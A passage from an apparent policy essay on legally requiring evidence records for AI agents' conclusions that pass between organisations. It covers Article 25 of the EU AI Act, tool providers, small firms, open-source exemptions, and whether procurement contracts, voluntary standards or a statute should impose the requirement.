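Tool providers are the difficult group to bind. The recall register's operator may have no contract with the company running the agent and may not know that agents use the register at all. Schnurr would limit duties under Article 25 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, partly to keep the rules from spreading to ordinary web services. This limit would exclude the register. A public register could still publish its totals and edition dates for everyone without a contract. For other services, the deployer could enter "unknown: the service gives no total".

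Schnurr also prefers information to travel along existing contracts, from each supplier to its own customer. This is more practical than requiring the final provider to find and contract with suppliers it has never dealt with, provided the contracts require each company to pass on the inherited fields unchanged instead of summarising them.

The AI Act selects systems by area of use, so it would miss the pump chain. A rule about evidence could instead apply when a conclusion passes from one organisation to another and someone will rely on it for a decision that could cause serious harm. It could start with claims that something is absent or safe, because readers can't check those by opening a single source. A regulator could keep a list of report types, as in Directive 206, so companies wouldn't have to guess which reports the rule covers.

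A short legal minimum is safer than a long one. It could consist of the exact claim, the sources with their editions and retrieval dates, the amount examined, the amount expected and the origin of each entry. These fields would have exposed the old register copy and the two unread pages, but not the common origin of the three web pages. Shared origins are often hard to trace, so a rule could require companies to pass on any they know about without having to find every one.

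Banning a conclusion because its record is missing would be too severe for most uses, and a missing record does not make a claim false. The rule could instead require the downstream organisation to label the claim "no evidence record" and recheck it before any high-stakes use. In an emergency, the upstream operator could supply the record later, as agencies can under Directive 206. Penalties should be heavier for a false figure than for an honest "unknown", or operators will have a reason to invent figures.

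Small firms need particular attention because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies, and some small firms may also follow simpler quality-management rules. Exempting small firms from an evidence rule would help them less than it seems, since one exempt agent can leave everyone downstream with incomplete records. A free logging tool and a shorter list of fields would do less damage to the chain.

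Open-source developers present a different problem because they often don't know who runs their software. Article 25 exempts third parties who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. The exemption doesn't extend to everyone who uses open-source software, and Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* notes that high-risk open-source systems remain within the Act. An evidence rule could likewise exempt the volunteer who publishes an agent but bind the company that sells the agent's conclusions.

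### Contracts, standards or a statute

Without waiting for legislation, a hospital could refuse to buy pump reports that lack the short list of fields, and could change the list when the contract comes up for renewal. A public health service could do the same for many hospitals at once. Directive 206 is closer to this approach than to a market-wide statute, because the government sets conditions for reports that it produces and uses itself.

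| Route | Who has to comply | How easily it can change | What follows from a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement terms | Suppliers who want the contract | At renewal | Refused delivery, withheld payment or damages | Small buyers have little bargaining power |
| Voluntary standard | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | When its committee agrees | Usually loss of a certificate, if there is one | Careless operators can ignore it |
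| Statute | Everyone within its scope | Slowly | Fines, orders or liability | A badly designed field affects the whole market |

These routes work best together. Buyers could first use procurement contracts to test the fields on real reports, including complete records that the gate should accept. A standards body could then settle the names and meanings of the fields that proved useful. This order would reveal a fault like the one in MATRIX while it affected only a few buyers.

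Contracts cannot cover everyone who bears the risk. A patient connected to the pump never agreed to the terms between the hospital and its supplier and cannot inspect the report. If the hospital accepts reports without records to save money, neither a procurement clause nor a voluntary standard protects that patient. A statute could, and so could liability for the resulting harm. The argument for making the record compulsory is strongest in such cases.
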